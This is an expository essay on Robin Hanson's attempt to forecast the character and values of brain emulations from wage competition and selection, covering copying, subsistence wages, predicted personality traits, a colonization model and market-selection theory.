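# Forecasting the Psychology of Future Minds from Economic Equilibrium

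## What does it mean to forecast the psychology of future minds with economics?

A few writers in economics and futures studies have tried to predict what minds in the far future will be like from how they would have to earn a living. They assume that a new technology has arrived and that the people or machines using it compete freely, then ask which abilities, habits and values competition would make common. They might conclude, for instance, that the typical future worker will be diligent, or religious, or calm about its own ending. Most of this work comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who trained in physics and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. His book *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) applies the method to a society of computer copies of human brains.

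### Ems

An em (short for emulation) is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run models of those cells, connected the same way, on a fast computer. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson told Fitch that this resembles porting old software. A programmer who can make a new computer imitate an old one can run the old programs without knowing how they work. Nobody can yet do this with a human brain, and Hanson guessed it might take about a century.

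The forecast depends on three properties of ems. The first is that they are cheap to copy. A new copy starts with all the memories and skills of the original, so nobody has to raise or train it, and the supply of workers can grow as fast as factories make hardware. All the copies descended from one human form a clan, and Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages.

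Ems can also run at different speeds. The cost of running one rises roughly in proportion to its speed, probably over a range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Hanson's best guess is that a typical em would run at a thousand times human speed, and so would experience more than eighty years in one calendar month. Ems could therefore do a great deal of work, and compete a great deal, in a short calendar time.

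Finally, an em's mind remains basically human. Hanson assumes that engineers will copy brains long before they understand them, so they can do little with an em except switch it on or off, copy it, erase it, or change its speed. He also allows for a limited set of tweaks, comparable to the effects of a psychiatric drug. Ems would therefore still fall in love, lose their tempers and strive for status, so a forecaster can draw on what psychologists know about people. Without this assumption, much less of that knowledge would apply, because a mind that engineers designed from scratch need not resemble a human one.

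The assumption is also vulnerable because it requires ems to arrive while human-like labor is still in demand. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson reported that veteran AI researchers typically said their field had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability in twenty years, a rate that would leave two to four centuries to go. Progress since then has been far quicker. A labor market in which ems face no serious rival looks less likely now than it did in 2016, which lowers the chance that the forecast will ever apply but does not affect its internal reasoning.

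### Two kinds of equilibrium

A market is in equilibrium when prices and wages have settled and no buyer, seller or employer would gain by changing what they do. Suppose the plumbers in a town earn far more than the electricians for work of similar difficulty. More school-leavers will take up plumbing, which lowers plumbers' pay until neither trade is the better choice. This takes years because plumbers take years to train. With ems, it would take about as long as copying a file and renting a computer. Owners and clans would keep making copies as long as one more copy could earn more than it cost to run.

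Wages would then settle near subsistence, barely covering the cost of keeping the worker in existence. For an em, that cost is mainly hardware rent. Hanson estimates that once engineers have scanned a thousand people who compete for jobs, and found a thousand useful tweaks, almost all wages will lie within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Ems on such wages need not go hungry or cold, since a pleasant virtual room costs almost nothing. This is Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Bryan Caplan, an economist who reviewed Hanson's book for Econlib, called the Malthusian model a colossal failure as an account of biological humans over recent centuries, but thought it would work well once minds could be copied like software. His agreement carries some weight because he found many of Hanson's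 other claims wildly overconfident.

An evolutionary equilibrium is a state in which no rival trait or strategy could spread by out-reproducing or out-earning those already common. One example is the roughly equal number of boys and girls at birth. If boys became scarce, the average boy would grow up to have more children than the average girl. Parents with an inherited tendency to have sons would then have more grandchildren, and the tendency would spread until boys were no longer scarce. Parents don't need to know about this balance for it to arise, whereas the school-leavers in the town were responding to a wage they could see.

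The forecaster needs both the market equilibrium, which gives the wage, and the evolutionary equilibrium, which gives the traits, because neither can be worked out properly without the other. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) explains why an economist who took people's wants as given would get the wrong wage for copied minds. If typical values stayed as they are, wages would stop falling somewhere above subsistence, because few capable people would agree to work for less. But the few who did agree would supply the copies, and the copies would share their willingness. Pay could then fall further, and the population would shift further toward minds of that sort. This shift is called selection, the process by which some kinds of mind become more common because they are copied, hired or funded more than others. Low wages also make selection harsher. Hanson told an audience that a lot depends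 on what people want in a rich society, while at subsistence a worker who neglects what survival requires disappears and is replaced.

### How this differs from other futurism

Hanson expects ems to reverse several trends of the last two centuries, with long working hours and a revival of religion. Most forecasts of social life extend trends, so a forecaster who saw rising incomes, smaller families, more leisure and weaker religion would probably expect more of each. Hanson argues that people drifted from the stricter values of farming societies because they grew rich enough to resist the old pressures, and that ems will not be rich. His forecast therefore depends on that account of the past, which he calls questionable though plausible enough. He still uses trends for some estimates. He bases his estimate that the em economy would double every few weeks partly on the time factories need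 to reproduce their own mass and partly on the historical pattern of growth rates.

Hanson takes a technology's arrival as given and asks what it would do to everything else, whereas other futurists try to predict which technologies will arrive, when, and at what price. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, he described this question as falling in a gap between two groups. Writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known physics, work out starships and virtual reality carefully but put them in societies whose economics he finds laughable. Professional economists understand societies better, but when they look more than a few years ahead, they almost always ignore particular technologies and reason about aggregate growth.

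Caplan calls the result "hard social science fiction", which is partly fair, although the book has no plot or characters. Unlike a novelist, who can choose a detail because it makes a good scene, Hanson is supposed to include one only where some accepted theory gives a reason for it.

He prefers to compare his work to that of economic historians, who try to describe a whole place and time and use theory to fill in what the documents leave out. He says he does the same with fewer details to anchor on. The comparison is a little generous, because a historian may find a ledger or a parish register that contradicts a bad theory, and no such records exist for ems.

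### The baseline scenario

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, then applies standard results from physics, engineering, economics, sociology and psychology to a world that contains them. When a question becomes hard, he moves on to the next. He has compared this to looking for keys under the lamppost, and defends it because he thinks theorists everywhere work that way. He assumes that practices nobody fully understands, such as swearing, will continue. He mostly leaves the transition aside and describes the new era after it has settled down, arguing that people who are used to their world are easier to predict than people who are anxious about where it is heading.

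Hanson collects the answers into a baseline scenario, a simple, internally consistent picture of the future that rests on stated assumptions and serves as a starting point for variations. A reader who doubts one assumption can change it and see what else has to change. Professional futurists more often write several scenarios that cover the main uncertainties, and Hanson complains that many of them treat a single straightforward scenario as taboo. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review in the journal *Futures*, Baum (2017) found his colleagues more open than that and saw no reason for them to reject the approach.

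Baum was less happy with some of the science behind it. To support the claim that ems would gain from crowding together in cities, Hanson cites a press article on Amazon's data centers. The article shows that the data centers are large, but not that em cities would be large for the same reasons. "Consensus science" can apparently mean anything from a textbook result to a loose analogy, so a reader has to check which one supports a given prediction.

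Another problem with the baseline is that Hanson sets each open parameter either to its most likely value or to a value simple enough to support further analysis, and the simple value may not be the most likely one. The most important case is his assumption of competitive markets with little regulation, which he lists in his interview with Fitch among the simplifications he makes to get concrete results. Supply and demand are easiest to analyze when there are many buyers and sellers and no one is in charge, but this is not evidence that governments would regulate lightly.

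### From uploads to ems

The main idea is more than twenty years older than the book. In the 1994 essay, published in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson called ems "uploads" and predicted that a Darwinian evolution of human values would become a powerful force again. He reasoned that selection still acts on ordinary humans but takes many generations, while the modern world changes within a few, so values never catch up with circumstances. Uploads, by contrast, could multiply as fast as factories could build brains for them, and a copy resembles its original far more reliably than a child resembles a parent. He expected most uploads to end up valuing life even when it was hard or short.

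Hanson (1998) next extended the idea beyond humans. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, he argued that a selection effect would eventually determine how colonists behave at the edge of an expanding interstellar civilization, whatever most of them had wanted at the start. He wrote the paper for astronomers, who had been guessing at the habits of alien societies by intuition, and recommended formal economic theory because it shows more clearly which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

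Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, retold the colonization story for general readers and set it a million years ahead. He wrote that this kind of reasoning requires enough variety among personalities, enough stability in them from one generation to the next, and enough generations. He thought it hard to say much about the kinds of minds such descendants would have, and kept to physical matters such as how fast they travel and how long they stay.

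The book is much bolder because it assumes that the future minds are ems, which begin as scans of living people. The forecaster then knows roughly what the candidates are like and only has to work out which of them would be copied most. Hanson could therefore use data on today's most productive workers to guess at the personality of ems, which he couldn't do for his colonists. The revised 2018 paperback kept the argument and had 18 percent more words, 42 percent more citations, and new sections on subjects including slavery and what might follow the em era.

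### What the forecast claims

Hanson says he wants to find what is likely to happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it". He argues that it is hard to decide how to change the future without some idea of where it would otherwise go, and he has told audiences that if they dislike the em world they should change it. His forecast is thus conditional, in that he predicts what will follow if certain assumptions hold, without claiming that they will. He puts the chance that the book is right in every respect below one in a thousand. In *Age of Em Paperback*, the Overcoming Bias post that announced the paperback, he claims at least a 5 percent chance that the analysis will usefully inform the real future. He argues that if twenty books on the future are worth having, one of them may as well cover a 5 percent scenario.

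That is a reasonable defense of writing the book, but it does not establish how much of it to believe. The condition "no special effort" is also ambiguous. Governments already routinely regulate wages, hours and the treatment of workers, so a world in which people carried on as usual might be much less competitive than the baseline.

The method's credibility also depends on several other questions. One is how a low wage would produce particular character traits. Even if competition does shape ems, it might determine only how they behave, and not what they want for its own sake. It might also favor docile slaves, or minds stripped of all leisure, over the eager professionals Hanson describes. Psychologists have studied people who live one life at one speed, and their findings may not hold for a worker with a million copies. The em era might last only a year or two by the ordinary calendar,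 so conditions might change again before the economy reached equilibrium. Laws or agreements among clans could restrict the copying that keeps wages low. Finally, a forecast that covers everything from the price of hardware to whether ems swear could be wrong in many places.

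## How does the method get from cheap copying to a list of character traits?

Hanson spreads the argument over chapters on labor, efficiency, work and culture. Assembled in order, it has six steps, and each needs its own premise.

1. Copying makes the supply of any kind of worker almost unlimited. This assumes that at least some capable people agree to the copying.
2. Wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware. This assumes that clans compete for work and that nobody restricts the number of copies.
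3. Employers take only the best worker for each job. This assumes that a mediocre mind costs as much to run as an excellent one.
4. About a thousand clans therefore earn most of the wages. This assumes that people differ enough in ability for the choice to matter, and that investors can tell who is best.
5. The personalities of those thousand humans become the personalities of nearly everyone. This assumes that engineers cannot separate a person's skill from the rest of the person.
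6. Low incomes then change how ems live and what they respect. This assumes that poverty pushes a society toward conformity, religion and hard work.

Most economists would recognize the reasoning in the first four steps. The last two concern personality, so Hanson has to draw on psychology and history.

### How a few willing workers set everyone's wage

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep whatever only one person can have, such as her spouse, her job and a painting she owns, and the copy will start without them. She has to decide whether the copy would find its life worth living. Since the copy can also draft contracts, that depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum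 standard of living.

She may agree even if the copy starts out in debt. If lawyers earn well above her minimum, a lender can pay for the new brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan and still be glad to exist. There is some income above which she will agree to another copy and below which she will refuse. Her other feelings move this threshold a little, since she might enjoy the company but dislike the extra competition for work.

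Many uploads, perhaps most, would turn the offer down, but this does little to hold wages up. The lawyers who accept will keep copying themselves until the wage drops to their own minimum, and the lawyers who refuse cannot stop them. The wage for contract law therefore ends up near the lowest that any willing lawyer will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of the profession consists of copies of one woman.

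Copies will also set out to learn professions that no upload has trained for, if the pay exceeds an upload's minimum by enough to cover the cost of training and somebody will lend the money. Hanson expected some trades to be harder for copies to take over. A thousand copies of one person tend to think alike, which is a handicap in creative work but may help in contract law, because standardized workers can build a reputation more easily.

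In a footnote to the essay, Hanson explains that by "a few" willing uploads he means enough of them that they can't conspire to keep wages high. In another, he explains that he means wages per product, not per hour. Suppose one lawyer will work for $4 an hour and takes two hours over a contract, while a quicker colleague insists on $6 an hour but needs only one hour. The slow lawyer's contract costs $8 and the quick lawyer's costs $6, so employers will copy the quick one even though her hourly wage is higher. An upload can therefore win work through ability as well as by accepting low pay. In 1994 Hanson put a lot of weight on people who would accept very little and still value their lives, but in the book he puts more on ability.

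### What the wage consists of

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked the same idea into a standard growth model, where competition pays each worker whatever one more worker would add to output. As long as only humans can do the work, their number grows slowly and the wage rises with output per person. Once machines can replace them, investors keep buying machines until one more of them earns only what it costs to own. The wage is then

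wage = (I + d) × P

where P is the price of a machine that can do one worker's job, I is the interest rate, and d is the rate at which such machines get cheaper. The owner gives up the interest on P and also loses d × P as the machine loses value, so the machine has to earn both back. Hanson has computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35 percent a year. With an invented price of $10,000 and an invented interest rate of 5 percent, a year of labor would cost $4,000, and two years later it would cost $2,000. Meanwhile the economy booms. Using growth figures that he considers conservative, Hanson has total output rising by 45 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent. Pay per worker falls anyway, because the number of workers grows faster still.

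He gave a more detailed formula for em wages in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. The wage in each type of job has three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training one em divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that job. The extra is included because a clan with no rival could charge much more, and a rival will pay for training only if it expects to get the money back.

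All the figures in this example are invented. Running an em costs $1 an hour in hardware and power, so an em who works eight hours and rests for sixteen costs $3 per hour of work. Training a lawyer costs $2 million, training a janitor costs $20,000, and each copy works 10,000 hours over its career. It takes an extra 30 cents an hour to attract a competitor.

| Worker | Hardware | Training | Competition | Hourly wage |
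|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lawyer, no copies | $3.00 | $200.00 | $0.30 | $203.30 |
| Lawyer, 1,000 copies | $3.00 | $0.20 | $0.30 | $3.50 |
| Janitor, 1,000 copies | $3.00 | under $0.01 | $0.30 | $3.30 |

Copying has almost eliminated the wage premium for an expensive education. The lawyer earns only 6 percent more than the janitor, though her training cost a hundred times as much. In a passage that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson concludes that smarter, healthier or prettier workers will also lose most of their wage advantage, because even the most skilled ems can be as plentiful as any other kind. Employers who now economize on lawyers would then hire more of them and fewer janitors. Only jobs that need very few copies would still pay well.

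It is less clear how far above hardware cost the typical wage would settle. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, who took the book's figure to be about double the hardware cost, argued that the gap should be zero, because any em who earned a surplus would lose the job to a similar em, perhaps its own copy, who asked for one cent less. Hanson replied that clans pay for training and marketing and recover the money through contracts that give them a share of each copy's wages. A copy under such a contract can't accept a job that pays bare subsistence, and clans that don't write such contracts go bankrupt. This is a good reason to include the training term in the formula, but that term is tiny in a job with thousands of copies, so it can hardly account for a doubling.

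Bayesian Investor's *Book review* raised the same issue, asking whether wages would be 50 percent or 1 percent above subsistence. A commenter, apparently Hanson, guessed that 10 percent is typical, with variation between individuals. That is far below a factor of four, though that figure is meant as an outer limit for almost all wages. The difference matters for the forecast of character because a thin margin leaves little room for workers who are less than the best.

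### Why employers would copy so few people

A rival clan whose members produce 20 percent less per hour than the lawyer in the table would have to work for $2.80 an hour to match the price of her contracts, but its hardware alone costs $3.00. Today a slightly worse lawyer can keep practicing for slightly less pay, but an em in that position cannot cover its hardware costs, even if it is willing to work for less. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* illustrates the employer's side with Google, which could fill a thousand openings for Ruby programmers by finding one very smart, hard-working person and copying her a thousand times.

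*Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson 2012) describes profit-seeking firms that try to scan the smartest, most conscientious and best-adapted workers they can find. The resulting ems would fall within the normal range of human personality but would be far from typical. Hanson's estimates of how many humans would supply most of the em population have varied. In 1994 he thought the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job if they had enough of a head start. He later told an audience that the number was probably a few hundred, and in the book it is a thousand. The number should exceed one, if only because different jobs need different talents. According to *Variations*, a later chapter, the top few clans would slowly take a larger share of the jobs as it became clearer which clans were best at which jobs.

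Little about character follows from cheap copying alone, so Hanson uses three kinds of inference, which he often doesn't separate. He predicts some traits by selection, because workers who have them are cheaper or better and so employers copy those workers more. He predicts others by correlation, because productive people today happen to have them. He predicts the rest by adaptation, because he expects people who become poor to take up the habits of poor societies.

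### Traits that make a worker cheaper

The best example of selection starts with mental fatigue. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's review, Hanson reports that fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and that rest restores it at about 1 percent a minute. Ten minutes of work therefore require one minute of rest, so breaks take up about 9 percent of the day, which Hanson rounds to a tenth.

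These two rates determine how much of the day goes on breaks but not how often the breaks come. Resting for one minute in every eleven minutes takes up the same share of the day as resting for one hour in every eleven hours. To get the length of a task, Hanson adds that people should not go much more than an hour or two between breaks, citing two studies of rest and work. He concludes that employers would design many em tasks to take about an hour.

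A rough calculation gives a similar answer if each task also has a start-up time. Suppose that a fresh copy spends c minutes reading its instructions, then works for T minutes until another fresh copy replaces it. At Hanson's rate of fatigue, it does as much work as a tireless worker would do in T − 0.0005T² minutes, and it uses T + c minutes of hardware time. If tasks are very short, too much of that time goes to reading instructions, and if they are very long, the worker gets too tired. The best length is √(c² + 2000c) − c. With an invented start-up time of two minutes, that is 61 minutes, and the copy does about 94 percent of what a tireless worker with no instructions to read would do in the same hardware time. An hour is therefore a sensible guess, but fatigue only weakly favors it. Tasks of half an hour or two hours would still achieve about 92 percent, and if the instructions took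 ten minutes to read, the best length would be more than two hours.

This prediction about work schedules becomes a prediction about character because of who would do the hour-long tasks. Hanson expects most em work to fall to "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a workday, or of a shorter task, and end or retire when it is over. He told io9 that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third of the hardware per hour of work that it would need if it also rested for sixteen. At the invented prices above, its hardware costs $1 per hour of work instead of $3. Whatever a spur learned is lost when it ends, which offsets some of the saving. In the book, Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three.

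Most people would presumably hate to be a spur. Hanson compares it to taking a drug at a party, knowing you won't remember anything the next day. You could spend the evening in terror because the person at the party is about to vanish, or you could think of the evening as something you won't remember. He predicts that ems will take the second view for economic reasons, not because it is philosophically correct. An em who takes it can do the same work for perhaps half or a third of the price, and no other difference between two good workers is likely to be as large. Employers only need to find a few capable people who already feel this way and copy them, so they don't have to persuade anyone.

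Hanson argued similarly in 1994 that investors would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, because such people would be most likely to repay a loan. Nobody would have to wait for the unsuitable to fail, so the population could change faster than under blind natural selection.

Employers can also select for age, because they can choose when in a worker's life to make the copies. People now reach their peak productivity at about 40 to 50. In the opening part of the book, Hanson puts the peak for most ems between a subjective age of 50 and a few centuries. The right age would depend on the job. Slate Star Codex quotes the book's figures for artists: among those who work by experiment, painters do their best work at about 46 to 52 and film directors at 45 to 63, whereas painters who start from a concept peak at 24 to 34. An employer can save a copy of a worker at the right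 age for the job and reuse it, so most working ems would be close to their best.

This kind of inference is the most secure of the three because it includes a reason why the trait is profitable, and sometimes an estimate of how profitable. But it is only as good as its account of what is profitable, and other writers have predicted much less cheerful workers from the same premises.

### Traits that productive people happen to have

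When an employer copies someone for her skill at drafting contracts, the copy also has her religion, her sense of humor and her sleeping habits, and engineers in the baseline scenario can't remove them. Hanson can therefore look up how productive people differ from everyone else today and expect ems to differ in the same ways, even if he doesn't know why those traits go with productivity.

Hanson gets most of the personality profile from this. He writes that because ems are more productive, they tend to be smart, conscientious, gritty, mindful, extraverted and agreeable, and not neurotic, as well as married, religious and early risers. Selection would also predict some of these traits, since employers have an obvious reason to want a conscientious lawyer. It is much less obvious why they would care whether she gets up early, so that prediction depends entirely on the correlation between early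 rising and productivity.

Hanson calls these "weak predictions". A thousand people out of eight billion is one in eight million. If productivity follows a bell curve, those people are all more than five standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If the relation holds all the way out to the extremes, the chosen thousand will average about one standard deviation above everyone else on that trait, and roughly 86 percent of them will be above the ordinary human average. With a correlation of 0.1 it would be about 70 percent, and with 0.5 practically all of them. These correlations are invented, but they show that such extreme selection can turn a modest tendency into a large majority without making every trait on the list universal. If early rising is only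 weakly linked to productivity, many ems would still dislike mornings.

The relation may not hold at the extremes, or for a mind with a million copies. Even under Hanson's assumptions, the strength of each correlation matters a great deal, and a list of adjectives leaves it out.

Hanson sometimes combines correlation with selection. He argues that employers will copy people near their peak age, then adds that psychologists have found older people prefer peace to excitement, form stronger attachments, lie less, commit fewer crimes, and are more trusting and composed. So he expects ems to have these traits too. The first step is about what employers want, but the second is only a pattern in today's data, and the conclusion can't be more reliable than that pattern.

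### Habits that come with poverty

The sixth step is different because it doesn't depend on which people employers choose. Hanson claims the same people would behave differently once they were poor. In the first part after the *Introduction*, he cites surveys in which the values of nations vary mainly along two axes, one of which runs from poor countries to rich ones. People in poor countries put more weight on conformity, security, religion, marriage, patriotism, hard work and trust in authority, while people in rich countries put more on individualism, tolerance, pleasure, nature and leisure.

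Hanson explains the pattern by going back to the beginning of farming. Humans had evolved to find wandering and foraging natural, but farming required them to stay put, do dull work, and accept property, rank and war. Farming societies got them to do this through strong pressure to conform and religions whose gods punished bad behavior. The pressure worked because people feared the consequences of defying it, and as they grew rich they drifted back toward foragers' tastes. Ems would be poor again and would have to live in ways a forager would find very strange. So Hanson expects the old pressures to return, bringing more respect for honor, order and hierarchy, and less interest in travel, leisure and variety.

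Ems are poor without being hungry, cold or ill. If physical hardship is what makes poor societies strict, ems might stay as easygoing as people in rich countries are now. Hanson partly answers this objection by pointing out that people in rich countries have kept some very farmer-like habits at work, where they put up with orders, rankings and tedium that most farmers would have refused, because they would otherwise risk their incomes. An em who could not pay for hardware would have even more at stake. That seems a fair reason to expect ems to be disciplined at work, but a weaker reason to expect them to be religious outside it.

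Hanson allows exceptions to the rule. He expects attitudes to sex to stay closer to those of foragers in a world where nobody needs sex to reproduce. He also says that wealth isn't the main reason why one individual is more liberal than another, so he needs a pattern that holds between whole societies. We can't safely conclude from such a pattern that a particular em would become devout when its wages fell.

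Adaptation also fits awkwardly with the rest of the method. Hanson predicts that ems will be agreeable because their originals were, which assumes that personality survives copying, poverty and centuries of subjective experience. He also predicts that they will become more traditional, which assumes that values shift with income. Both assumptions can be true, since temperament is probably more stable than opinions about authority. But a forecaster who can use either one needs to say in advance which traits are fixed and which will change.

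### The resulting profile

In the book's *Introduction* and summary, Hanson describes workers who love their jobs, have the ability of Olympic medalists or heads of state, and feel grateful to exist. He then lists forty-six adjectives that he expects to fit ems better than they fit people today. Many of these don't describe character. For example, ems are beautiful and clean because they live in virtual reality, and immortal because they are computer files that someone can keep running. The main psychological predictions fall roughly into the following groups.

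| Predicted trait | Kind of inference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calm about ending a short-lived copy | Selection | Saves half or more of the hardware cost |
| Willing to make copies at low pay | Selection | The unwilling leave few copies |
| Very able, and near peak age | Selection | Hardware costs the same for a worse worker |
| Smart, conscientious, gritty | Selection and correlation | Useful at work, and common among productive people |
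| Extraverted, agreeable, mindful, not neurotic | Mostly correlation | Common among productive people |
| Early-rising | Correlation | Common among productive people |
| Peaceful, trusting, composed | Selection for age, then correlation | Common among older people |
| Married, religious | Correlation and adaptation | Common among productive people and in poor societies |
| Work-centered, perhaps 12 hours a day | All three | Cheaper, common among productive people, and usual in poor societies |
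| Respectful of honor, order and hierarchy | Adaptation | Usual in poor societies |

Hanson makes no firm prediction about several other traits that differ between cultures, including tolerance of inequality and emotional expressiveness, because he sees no clear link between them and productivity. This restraint is in his favor, since a looser method would have let him predict those traits too.

The sorting is useful mainly because the three kinds of inference fail under different conditions. If engineers learned to edit minds freely, employers could keep a lawyer's diligence while changing when she goes to bed, and predictions based only on correlation would no longer hold. Those based on selection would still hold, and might even become more extreme. If a wage floor kept ems comfortably above subsistence, there would be little reason to expect a return to the values of poor societies, though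 firms would still prefer to copy smart and conscientious people. The table lists two supports for the prediction about religion, but both are indirect, and neither includes an account of what a devout em would do better at work than an equally diligent atheist. The prediction that ems will be calm about ending has only one support, but it is probably safer, because employers can see how much that attitude saves them on hardware.

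## Does competition fix what minds value, or only how they behave?

An employer who runs a short-lived copy of a lawyer can check whether it finished drafting a contract before it ended, but its motives are harder to check. One lawyer may find contracts absorbing, while another may find them tedious but work just as hard because her clan is saving to build a cathedral in a thousand years. If the two produce equally good contracts at the same price, employers have no reason to copy one more than the other.

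Contract law is a final value for the first lawyer, who wants it for its own sake, and an instrumental aim for the second, who pursues it only as a means. Wealth, skill and copies are useful for nearly any purpose, so agents with very different final values can have the same instrumental aims. Hanson predicts what ems will want as well as what they will do. To predict what they will want from competition alone, he needs a reason why the lawyer who dreams of cathedrals should become rarer than the one who loves contracts.

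### The long-run argument

Hanson's most general argument doesn't depend on ems. If circumstances stay the same for long enough, the kinds of agents that leave the most successors will make up nearly the whole population. Almost everyone will then behave in nearly the best way to continue their own kind.

Rapid innovation would prevent this, because the best habits would change before selection caught up. Hanson therefore assumes, in his chapter about the world a million years from now, that technology has reached physical limits and that nearly everyone has the same machines, so competitors differ only in how they use them. A government that controlled who could reproduce would also prevent it, and he assumes there is none.

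The conclusion so far is only about behavior, but Hanson extends it to values in his 2021 post *On Evolved Values*. He argues that selection makes creatures act roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. Humans instead have a jumble of habits and desires that happened to produce descendants in the past. But Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants. A simple, abstract aim should work better than a jumble of habits when surroundings are new and varied. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

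He expects it to hold under almost any social arrangement. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection will favor people who please mobs, and under a dictator it will favor people who please the dictator. In both cases, pleasing the powerful is a means to having descendants.

The step from behavior to values is weaker than the step before it. Hanson gives a good reason why an abstract aim might beat a jumble of habits, but it doesn't show the aim has to be descendants. A mind that wants cathedrals, and understands that it needs descendants to build them, can also work out how to have descendants in new surroundings. In a note added to the post, Hanson concedes there may be many equilibria, including some where maximizing reproduction also maximizes another set of values. He doubts that these would last.

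In another post, *Long Views Are Coming*, he leaves even more room for values to differ. He expects competition to favor organizations and cultures that care about the distant future and can plan for it, but adds that they may still fight over which direction the future should take. Such fights are easier to imagine if these groups want different things.

### The colonization model

Hanson worked out one version of the argument mathematically in 1998. In his model of interstellar colonization, a small craft called a seed lands at a star and founds a colony. The colony grows for a while and then launches more seeds toward stars farther out. Many seeds hit dust or break down on the way. The first seed to reach an empty star claims it, because Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in stars without colonies.

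In a slightly simplified form, the model needs two equations:

survivors per colony = R(s) / (C × A(x))

speed of advance = x / (s + x/v)

Here s is how long a colony grows before it launches seeds, R(s) is the amount of resources it can use by then, and C is the amount needed to make one seed. The distance to the next star is x, the seed's speed is v, and A(x) is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the trip.

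Colonies at the front must advance at the highest speed that still leaves each of them at least one surviving successor on average. If they averaged more than one, some of their descendants could leave a little earlier or fly a little farther, losing more seeds but still keeping up their numbers while pulling ahead. This continues until colonies at the front average exactly one surviving successor and all their other growth has gone into speed.

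Suppose, for example, that a colony can launch one seed after ten years, and that the number of seeds it can launch rises with the cube of the time it waits. Seeds fly at half the speed of light, and about 63 percent of them fail in every two light-years. The best plan is then for the colony to wait 27 years and send its seeds six light-years.

| Strategy | Wait at each star | Seeds launched | Survivors per colony | Speed of advance |
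|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 15 years | 3.4 | 0.17 | 22% of light speed |
| Fastest sustainable | 27 years | 20 | 1 | 15% of light speed |
| Unhurried | 60 years | 216 | 11 | 8% of light speed |

The hasty colonists die out. The unhurried ones could have eleven successful offspring per colony if they could find empty stars, but faster colonists have already taken the stars ahead. Only colonists with the middle strategy remain at the front, whatever most of the original colonists wanted. If some of those at the front spent five more years at each star building a cathedral, without launching any more seeds, they would be about 170 light-years behind the rest after ten thousand years.

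Hanson also derives what he calls the value that colonists place on landing at a given place and time. It equals the number of their seeds expected to land successfully, multiplied by the value of landing where those seeds land. Once the wave of colonization has settled into a steady shape, this formula implies that colonists have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the wave. They would trade a landing now for an equally good one a million years later, if it were no farther behind the front.

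The formula describes only how colonists choose, so it doesn't show what they want. A colony might expand quickly because it values speed for its own sake, or because its founders ordered it to take as many stars as possible and build cathedrals once none were left. Until the stars ran out, both colonies would wait 27 years and launch 20 seeds, so the model treats them as the same and a rival couldn't tell them apart.

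### What markets select for

Economists have used a similar argument about firms since the mid-twentieth century. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces it to a dispute over whether firms maximize profits. Critics said managers had neither the information nor the tools to do so. Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman replied that managers didn't need them, because firms that happen to act like profit maximizers will grow and the others will lose money. They concluded that economists can make predictions as if every firm knew how to maximize its profits.

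The "as if" is useful because it lets economists ignore what managers are thinking, but for the same reason it is little help in predicting those thoughts. It may also be wrong about how managers behave. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximize their expected dividends almost surely fail eventually, because they pay out money that could have carried them through a bad period. After a long time, practically all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximize expected dividends.

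Patience has a more dependable effect. Take two investors who start with equal wealth and always earn the same returns. Each year one of them keeps 98 percent of his wealth and spends the rest, and the other keeps 99 percent. Since their returns are equal, the ratio of their wealth changes only through what they keep:

(0.99 / 0.98)^500 ≈ 160

After 500 years, the more patient investor is about 160 times richer than the other and has more than 99 percent of their combined wealth. We can conclude that the money will end up with someone who saves, but not what she is saving for or what she buys with the 1 percent of her wealth she spends each year. She might be saving to build a cathedral, to fund a war or just to have more money.

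Blume and Easley give a general formula for who survives in such a market. It uses the investor's discount factor, which is the weight she gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. In their simplest example, an investor with a discount factor of 0.99 keeps exactly 99 percent of her wealth. The formula is

survival index = log(discount factor) − error in beliefs

where the error is a standard measure of how far her probabilities are from the true ones. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually has almost nothing to consume.

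Patience can therefore make up for somewhat inaccurate beliefs. Suppose the two investors bet on a fair coin every year. The one who keeps 98 percent knows that the coin is fair, and the one who keeps 99 percent thinks it comes up heads 55 percent of the time. Her mistake lowers her score on the index by about 0.005 a year, but her patience raises it by 0.010, so she still ends up with nearly all the wealth. The market price of a bet on heads then settles at her mistaken estimate of 55 percent. Her error would cancel out her patience if she thought the chance of heads was about 57 percent.

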